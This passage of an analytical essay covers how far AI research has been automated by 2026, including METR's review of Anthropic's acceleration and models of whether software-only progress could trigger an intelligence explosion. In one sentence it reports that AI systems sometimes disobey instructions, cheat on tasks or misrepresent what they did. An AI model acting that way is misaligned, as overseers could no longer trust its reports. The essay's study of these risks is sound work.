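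*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable result. It gave models the research literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Human papers scored only 11% to 14% against one another on the benchmark's measure of shared ideas, and the models reached about 18% of that human level. The models often picked the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the unmatched ones lowest, so the models are unlikely to have scored badly because their ideas were better than the ones people pursued. Several of the six models were small or cheap, so the best systems would probably do better.

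AI's research taste is strongest when someone else has chosen the question and supplied a way to score the answers. Much of AI developers' daily work fits that description, but setting a laboratory's direction does not. This weakness may not last, since the efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the quality of the models' final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

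### Developers know this job best

An AI developer that wants to automate its own research already has its code, experiment logs and results, and it can record what its researchers type, whereas a company that wants to automate insurance claims has to persuade an insurer to share its records. Davidson and colleagues think chip research is harder to automate than AI research, partly because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that do not build AI. The tasks in chip research are also more varied, and the experiments have to be done physically.

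Text records are also unusually useful for programming because a program's text is the work itself, whereas most writing about other jobs only describes the work or gives advice. Reed points out that knife fighting, for example, has no equivalent of GitHub, the website where programmers share code. A short forum post, *AI development as the first fully-automated job*, suggests that workers in other fields may stall when asked to help automate their skills, but people who work in AI accept the risk of automating their own and automate whatever they can.

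The records are least helpful for research taste, because they show which experiments a researcher ran but not always why she rejected the alternatives. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimates that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the double digits. If so, the best examples of judgement come from very few people. Researchers develop taste over years from a few projects, but current training methods usually need far more examples.

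The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) were also sceptical about automating the generation of ideas, which they thought would be harder to automate than engineering. They expected the next advances to be in coding and were right, which gives some weight to their doubts about ideas. Ege Erdil, whose start-up Mechanize makes training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer in 2025 that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering alone, and that AI research would be "vastly more difficult". AI can now do fairly simple software engineering alone, but Erdil could still be right about AI research.

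### Incentives

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every developer serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and automates other jobs mainly to earn or raise money. On this account, research automation would advance steadily because companies are already taking every easy gain. Teachers and novelists would notice little at first, then see their work change abruptly once developers had automated research and turned to other jobs.

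The software loop's short generation time strengthens this incentive, though it doesn't make research any easier to automate. A model that writes better training code helps with the next model much sooner than one that does bookkeeping to earn money for chips.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that AI researchers earn very high salaries. If the first capable AI workers are scarce and expensive to run, companies will use them to replace highly paid people. Few regulations require a human to do AI research, and it tolerates mistakes better than surgery does, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. But each bad idea a developer tests uses scarce computing power, which weakens this last point.

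### Epoch AI's objection

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue, partly on economic grounds, that ordinary jobs will be automated before AI research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, and they calculate that research and development has produced only about a fifth of the country's growth in labour productivity since 1988. A company also captures only part of the benefit of its research, because others learn from it. Developers should therefore earn more by automating ordinary jobs than by automating research.

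The other part concerns ability:

1. A researcher's job consists of much more than abstract reasoning.
2. To replace a researcher completely, AI must act on its own initiative, operate ordinary software, work with colleagues, keep a complex project coherent over a long time, and handle images and other inputs as well as text. In many fields it must also handle equipment.
3. An AI system with these abilities could do most routine jobs too.
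4. Automation will therefore have spread through much of the workforce before AI can fully take over research.

Erdil and Barnett support the first two steps with a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do. They estimate that abstract reasoning is enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. But the top task is handling toxic materials safely, and AI research doesn't require that or most of the other physical work. It still requires initiative and long, coherent work, so the second step holds for AI research in a weaker form.

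The third step is more doubtful. Reed argues that models become good at what they practise, and that developers lack the data models would need to practise most jobs. If so, an AI system could run a research project for months and still be poor at managing a shop. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right that the same system could do almost any office job, it would start work at its developer first. Other employers would have to buy it, test it and reorganise around it, while the developer could assign it to research the day it was ready.

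The economic argument is about where most of AI's value will come from, but AI research could produce a small share of that value and still be automated first. A developer can sell a model to accountants while using the same model for its own research. It has to choose between the two only when chips are scarce, and then the higher revenue from customers is a reason to give research fewer chips.

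### Partial automation

Erdil and Barnett's conclusion is about fully replacing researchers, but research can speed up well before that. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* lists tasks that developers can automate separately, such as checking code for bugs, spotting anomalies in data and flagging runs that go wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and none requires good taste in choosing research questions. Developers can score AI's attempts at them or train it to imitate their staff.

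Erdil and Barnett reply that programming libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated parts of research without any dramatic acceleration. A commenter on the post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* countered that AI coding had only recently become really good, and that organisations had not had time to adapt. Both points fit Amdahl's law, by which automating a small share of the work brings only a small gain. Partial automation can therefore start the acceleration despite the objection, but the objection is still strong against forecasts of research running fifty times faster, which require AI to do nearly everything.

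### Mathematics and software engineering

Comparing AI research with other fields can help show which reasons for expecting its early automation matter most. If data on workflows and competition between developers mattered most, automation should be much further along in AI research than in mathematics, where developers have no special access to how people work and a new proof seldom helps to build the next model. If automatic scoring mattered most, mathematics and programming should advance together, and AI research mainly in the parts that computers can score. The table shows roughly how far each reason applies to different kinds of work.

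| Work | Digital | Quick, reliable scores | Developers have the data | Results directly improve AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering in AI research | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing AI research questions | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Yes |
| Mathematical proof | Yes | Often | Partly | Rarely |
| Software for other industries | Yes | Often | Partly | Rarely |
| Chip research | Partly | In some design tasks | Rarely | Yes, after a delay |
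| Most other office work | Mostly | Rarely | Rarely | No |

Progress so far matches the scoring column most closely. AI has improved quickly at mathematics and programming, but more slowly at choosing research questions, even though developers have a strong incentive to automate that work. Programming is not an entirely independent test, because it makes up much of AI research and developers have worked hard to automate it for their own use. Mathematics is a clearer test, and it suggests that a reliable way to check answers matters more than a strong incentive.

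The argument therefore applies to digital work with checkable results, and AI research fits that description only in part. But an explosion could still begin with AI research even if some other jobs were automated first. If AI automated mathematics a year earlier, the world would have many new theorems but not necessarily better AI. AI research only has to be automated before the other work that could drive a feedback loop, such as chip research, chip production and a large share of the ordinary economy. The case for this narrower claim is much stronger, since chip-making requires physical work and most ordinary jobs lack both scores and data.

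If AI automates AI research before other work, AI progress will speed up inside AI developers while chip factories and most offices carry on much as before. Progress could then slow down again. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on the returns to research, which aren't affected by the order in which AI automates jobs.

The early gains might also be narrow. Reed grants that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Automated researchers in a data centre could raise a model's score on a negotiation test without knowing whether it had become better at negotiating with people. To find out, they would have to test it in real negotiations, which take as long as the people on the other side need.

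## How far AI research has been automated

By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at leading AI developers and completed many research tasks with little help, but people still set the direction and often had to step in. The developers themselves produced most of the supporting figures. The main outside evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. After studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

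### What developers report

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Chan and colleagues report from the company's data that AI wrote more than 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share in January 2025. OpenAI says its agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code and, to varying degrees, to come up with research ideas. Neither of these two statements measures how much of the company's research AI does.

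Anthropic tries to measure how far AI research has been automated. It counts Claude, its family of models, as "leading" a piece of research if Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. The share of research that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the 26% would be too high if they gave Claude too much credit. But a constant bias would not easily produce such a steep rise.

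Ramez Naam's sceptical essay from September 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the research tasks but completed none fully autonomously, the top level of Anthropic's scale. A person therefore still supervised the work included in the 26%.

OpenAI's figures show that its research agents often needed human help. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Its agents completed some tasks of four to eight hours, but a person had intervened in more than half of those successes. Naam points out that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months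 of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the period as a whole.

Small failure rates compound over a long project. If an agent succeeded at each short task 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete five in a row only 47% of the time, and a working day of 32 such tasks less than 1% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so they should do better, but the calculation shows why a researcher can't yet leave an agent unsupervised for a week.

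The lack of improvement by July is harder to interpret. Researchers decide which tasks to hand to AI, and they may give a better model harder tasks of the same length. Success rates could then stay level while the models improved.

Supervision also matters because, as Chan and colleagues note, AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they did. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

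### Tests of longer tasks

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model is estimated to succeed half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and most of the tasks are in programming. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic quotes METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, as "at least" 16 hours.

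METR could give only a lower bound because the model had reached the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks in a test, the results don't show whether its limit is 20 hours or 200. Longer tasks are hard to add because someone has to spend days on each one to measure how long it takes.

The horizon is also much shorter if the model has to be reliable. Naam puts it at about three hours for the same model at 80% success. For a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, he estimates about four hours, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb that the horizon roughly doubles with every five points on its capabilities index. That is 16 times the 15 minutes in OpenAI's own data. *AI 2027* had forecast about 11 hours by July 2026, which is 44 times OpenAI's figure.

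Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. He concedes that the tasks differ, which weakens the comparison considerably. A benchmark task usually comes with a clear goal and everything needed to complete it, whereas a task in a working laboratory may depend on things only the staff know. This difference is also a reason to doubt that a 16-hour horizon means an AI could replace a researcher for two working days.

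Other tests cover more of the research process. In one, AI receives the code and data behind a published paper, reruns everything and checks whether the results match. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Replication starts from someone else's idea, but Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. AI can therefore carry out every step of a small project, though workshop standards are usually lower than those of main conferences, and one accepted paper doesn't show how often the pipeline fails.

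### More code is not the same as more progress

A company whose AI writes four-fifths of its code doesn't make progress five times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The company recognised this as a case of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall speedup.

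Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, examined what a rise in code output implies about research. Suppose that researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, that each project needs both in fixed proportions, and that only coding gets faster. Even instant coding would then at most double the number of projects they finish, and therefore their code output. If code output more than doubles, at least one assumption must be wrong. AI may have sped up the other work too, or people may be producing code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing.

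The second explanation implies that the average line of code is worth less than before. Someone in the discussion of Kwa's post described how this can happen in product development: a team that can write code more easily can test more ideas but still finds good ones about as often as before. Similarly, a researcher may spend five minutes building a tool that saves ten. That is worth doing, but a few hundred lines of such code add much less to progress than a better training method that takes ten lines.

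Asking staff how much faster they work avoids counting code but has other problems. In informal polls and interviews at Anthropic in October 2026, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

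METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. In May 2026, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the earlier survey it cited had a small sample and overly coarse questions. Previous METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

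### METR inside Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. It saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore cannot check much of the argument for themselves.

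The main published evidence is a graph of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the central result, quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

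The estimate depends on which models and methods are used. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic's earlier figure, in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was lower because it left out the newest unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the results of METR's other analyses.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
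|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main figure, with those models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR is confident that computing power did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic keeps increasing the compute it uses to train its models, but it was already doing so before October 2025. That growth would have had to speed up to explain the acceleration, and it did not. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, none of these can explain how long it has lasted.

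METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic, now moving at about 1.9 times its old pace, would be moving at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check it. METR was told that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

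The acceleration could be smaller than it looks. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are the tasks AI learns fastest. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He also said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

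### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the acceleration of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this threshold as two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the reason is automation rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

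In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had not reached this point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had told prospective investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its review, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

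The published estimate is 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true pace could be above or below 2. But the policy also counts progress that the company expects. If AI's contribution is growing, as METR believes, Anthropic would have to expect the pace to pass 2 soon even if it hasn't yet.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more.

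1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If each supplied half of the old pace and computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. A threefold gain then takes nine times the labour, and a twofold gain takes four times.
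3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. After several months, Cotra guesses, it is about ten times what people could do alone.

She finds it striking that staff reported a similar figure, about twelve. The agreement means little because METR considers the polls so weak, and her own result depends heavily on the inputs. If labour mattered more than experiments, so that doubling labour raised the pace by 74% instead of 41%, tripling algorithmic progress would take only about four times the labour. If the overall pace had risen by a factor of 1.4, as it does in METR's analysis with other developers' models, the first two steps would give a factor of just over three.

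By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain would also require AI to speed up or take over work that used to fill at least 90% of a researcher's working time. That is possible at a company where Claude helps with more than 90% of tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with agents like OpenAI's, which often need help after 15 minutes. Anthropic's newest unreleased models may be much better than the ones OpenAI measured. If they aren't, the researchers' gain is probably well below tenfold, which would mean either that Anthropic's true acceleration is smaller or that labour matters more than Cotra assumes.

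### Naam's argument from the trend

Before METR published its assessment, Naam had argued that automation was achieving less than people thought. Developers were reporting far more AI-written code and AI-led research, yet their models did not seem to be improving any faster, as they should have been if AI had taken over much of the research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists this among Naam's main points, along with the short stretches of work that OpenAI's agents could finish alone.

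In reply, thezvi argues that the public trend leaves out the strongest models. thezvi grants that a graph of released models can support Naam's view, since it shows steady progress apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. But Anthropic finished training three stronger models between July and October 2026 that had not been released when METR wrote, and adding them to the graph makes the line clearly steeper. On this account, Naam was using data several months old, which is a long time if the pace has just doubled.

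The reply is fairly strong for Anthropic but doesn't extend far beyond it. The trend rests on only three models, and the company designed the index that measures them. The estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, which suggests that the field as a whole has accelerated less. Naam's observation about autonomy also still holds, since METR found that AI mostly assists people. He doubts that autonomous research, when it comes, will lead to a runaway loop, but he never denied that AI makes researchers more productive.

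The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but point out that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the last. An acceleration that depends on rising spending could end when the money runs out. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated in September, before METR's figures were available, that the loop does not yet sustain itself.

Evidence from the other large developers consists mostly of remarks by their leaders. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, collects several from the autumn of 2026. Google co-founder Sergey Brin described the company as "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of models. The blog also reports that in November OpenAI rated a new version of its Astra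 model "High" for self-improvement. None of this measures pace, and no outside group has examined Google or OpenAI as METR examined Anthropic.

### Which paths the evidence favours

The evidence favours a gradual start inside AI developers, much as Cotra predicted in 2023. Anthropic is progressing at twice the old pace, which is still far from an intelligence explosion, but it is the first independent sign that using AI for AI research has begun to speed up progress as well as change how people work.

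This evidence gives little support to Yudkowsky's picture of a single system rewriting itself, since the gains came from many copies of a model assisting a human staff. It has almost no bearing on Byrnes's alternative, in which a small group finds a far more efficient learning algorithm, because nobody would expect such a discovery to show up in the productivity of people working on language models.

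METR's finding on computing power also counts against the money loop as the cause of this acceleration, because if revenue had driven it by paying for larger training runs, training compute would have grown faster than before. More chips for experiments might still have helped, but the redactions make it impossible to tell how much. Learning from deployment could have contributed through better training data, although there is no evidence of it in what METR was able to publish. A company can double the pace of its software research without building robots or chip factories, so a hardware-led explosion remains about as likely as before.

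## Whether software gains alone can keep progress accelerating

Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, but that speed-up could later fade. For an intelligence explosion to begin in software, each improvement has to expand the AI workforce by enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, without extra chips. Economists model this with an equation in which the outcome depends on two exponents.

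### The equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995, in a model of economic growth. Applied to AI research, it is

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and Ȧ is the speed at which it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that the two exponents stand for two kinds of diminishing returns.

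The first exponent, λ, describes crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating.

The second, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate of efficiency falls by a factor of 2^β each time efficiency doubles. With β at 1, if the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four.

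Human researchers have avoided this slowdown because their numbers have kept growing. To see how much growth they need, divide the equation by A:

Ȧ/A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Efficiency grows at a constant rate if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. It then doubles λ/β times for every doubling of researchers, and this ratio is *r*, the returns to research. Economists can therefore estimate *r* by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of the workforce over a period when people did all the work.

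Once AI does all the research, labour no longer depends on hiring. It equals K, the compute that runs the AI researchers, multiplied by the efficiency with which they use it. Putting K × A in place of L gives

Ȧ/A = δ × K^λ × A^(λ − β)

If K stays fixed, the growth rate rises with A when λ is greater than β and falls when λ is smaller. Progress therefore accelerates when λ/β is above 1.

Ord uses *r* for a different number, 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation for Ȧ after the substitution. The threshold is again 1, but the two numbers usually differ away from it. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's number is 1.5, so a value from one paper can't be used directly in another paper's formula. Below, *r* always means the ratio.

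Forethought illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled its efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months and progress slows, but if it takes three papers, they need only a month and a half. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

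### Two cases

If λ is 1 (no crowding) and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months, a modest difference in β leads to very different futures.

| | β = 0.7 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* (λ/β) | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| Ord's number (1 + λ − β) | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| Change in growth rate with each doubling | Rises by 23% | Falls by 16% |
| Length of the first three doublings | 6, 4.9 and 4.0 months | 6, 7.1 and 8.5 months |
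| Time needed for 11 doublings | About 2.4 years | About 15 years |

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which alone would double the growth rate. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides the rate by 2^0.7, or about 1.62, when β is 0.7. Each doubling therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2 ÷ 1.62, or about 1.23. After about 11 doublings, the growth rate is ten times its starting value and efficiency is about 2,000 times higher. If nothing interrupted the process, infinitely many doublings would occur within 32 months.

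When β is 1.25, the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas divides the growth rate by about 2.38, which more than cancels the gain from doubling the workforce. Progress therefore slows but never stops completely.

Progress can stay fast for a while even as it slows. Forethought considers a case where *r* is 0.7 and automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. At the recent pace of one doubling every six months or so, the same gain would take two and a half years. A large initial speed-up could therefore cause much of the disruption people expect from an explosion, even with *r* below 1.

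Human population growth once accelerated, much as AI progress might. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) notes that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and also had more ideas about how to farm it. Population growth has slowed since then, and Davidson and colleagues expect any acceleration in AI to end too, as progress approaches physical limits.

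### Estimates of *r*

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the number of people improving the algorithms. Forethought does this for computer algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so *r* is 28 ÷ 7 = 4. Forethought gives this figure little weight. If the number of people improving those algorithms grew by 14% a year, *r* would be 2.

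Epoch AI has estimated *r* more carefully for particular fields. Its central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The spread suggests that *r* depends heavily on the field, so the figures for chess or logic may be a poor guide to *r* for the AI systems that would do research.

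Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill studied three subfields of AI research and measured labour by counting the different authors who published in each. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. But the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third rules out a process that fades.

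Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, use their judgement to adjust the historical figures. Most estimates cover only the efficiency of training. They think that improvements made after training, such as better tools for a finished model, could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could raise it by a similar factor. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was growing during the historical period and would not be growing in the software loop.

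Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, makes similar adjustments and arrives at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Its model holds computing power constant and assumes that AI labour grows in proportion to software quality.

| Estimate | Basis | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency and author counts in three subfields | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 across the three 90% intervals |
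| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | Historical estimates, adjusted by judgement | None given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | Historical estimates, adjusted by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

These estimates overlap partly because they share evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three teams had used separate data. The adjustments matter as much as the data, because a factor of two is enough to move most of the historical values across the threshold. Davidson and colleagues' estimate of about a 50% chance that the software loop accelerates on its own is reasonable given such weak evidence.

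### How fast progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's figures would mean for the pace of progress. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes 76% as long as the doubling before it. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is one estimate of today's pace, and round up to nine doublings:

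4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

On these figures, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation, if *r* stayed this high and nothing else slowed it. The estimate is conservative in one respect, because it assumes progress starts at today's pace, with no initial speed-up from automation.

However, the value of λ is hard to accept. Ord's explanation of the equation limits λ to 1 or less, since crowding can only reduce what extra researchers achieve. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. They may have helped each other that much, but it seems more likely that something else that grew along with their numbers, such as computing power, caused part of the progress.

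If λ were 1 and β were still 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and progress would not accelerate. This is probably too pessimistic, because steady past growth is better evidence for the ratio of the two exponents than for either one alone, so a lower λ would come with a lower β. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed at about 1.39, progress would still accelerate, but reaching ten times the pace would take about 23 months instead of 17. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly.

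### Why the past is a poor guide

The most serious problem is that computing power and research labour grew together. If researchers found a better algorithm only because they had more chips, estimates based on the historical record overstate what their labour could have achieved with a fixed supply. Some algorithms also help much more at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the main phase of training was about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Both points suggest that *r* would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

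But Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more chips and looked for algorithms that would use them. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for other kinds of improvement, and nobody knows how many they would find. Historical data can't settle this because developers have never had to work with a fixed supply.

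Research labour is also hard to count. A study that counts only people who publish on image recognition misses those in neighbouring fields whose ideas also improved image recognition. A wider definition includes people who contributed nothing. As Chan and colleagues explain, these errors distort *r* only if the number of missing or extra people grew at a different rate from the rest, which probably happened because AI attracts newcomers so quickly.

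Most estimates of *r* concern the compute needed to train AI systems, and savings there may not enlarge the workforce in the way the equation assumes. If systems need half as much compute to run, a developer can run twice as many of them. More efficient training instead lets a developer build a more capable model with the same chips. Chan and colleagues have to assume that this is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption could overstate the benefit, or understate it, since one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

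Researchers have not agreed on a scale for measuring capability. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate when measured in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is a logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so, as Ord notes, the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. Any claim that a new ability "doubled" an AI's value to research involves a similar choice of scale, and Forethought's upward adjustment for capabilities depends on that choice.

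Even a perfect estimate of *r* for the past would come from conditions unlike those after AI automates research. Economists have tested equations of this type mainly on industries that grew by a few percent a year, with workforces that grew gradually. A developer that has automated its research might add millions of automated researchers within months. *r* could also be lower by the time AI takes over the work, because the easiest ideas may have run out. Forethought argues that an explosion is therefore more likely if automation comes soon.

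Ord questions the form of the equation. If growth depends on a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. But if each researcher becomes slightly more productive as the workforce grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size, the growth rate still rises, but more gently, and efficiency doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would fit either pattern equally well. The distinction matters less for the definition based on pace, since either kind of growth could compress years of progress into months. Ord also argues that growth can't become infinite unless generation time shrinks towards zero, which again concerns the mathematical definition.

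Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments would now improve the evidence more than other approaches. Their estimates are among the best available, but a central value above 1 still does not establish that software progress will accelerate.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

The equation for full automation can't reveal how strong the loop is today, while people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this by multiplying three links:

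return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency

If the product is above 1, acceleration sustains itself. They have rough figures for the first and third links and solve for the second.

The first link compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort, counting both people and experiment compute. On the estimate used, efficiency has tripled each year. Staff and chips at the leading developers have each grown about as fast, so the return on research effort, which is the ratio of the two growth rates, is about 1.

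For the third link they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, a doubling of training compute went with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. In their units, which use natural logarithms, this link is 6.5. The second link therefore has to exceed

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

or about 15% more research effort for each point on the index. Put another way, if efficiency doubles and the index rises by 4.5 points, the better AI must roughly double research effort for progress to keep up its pace.

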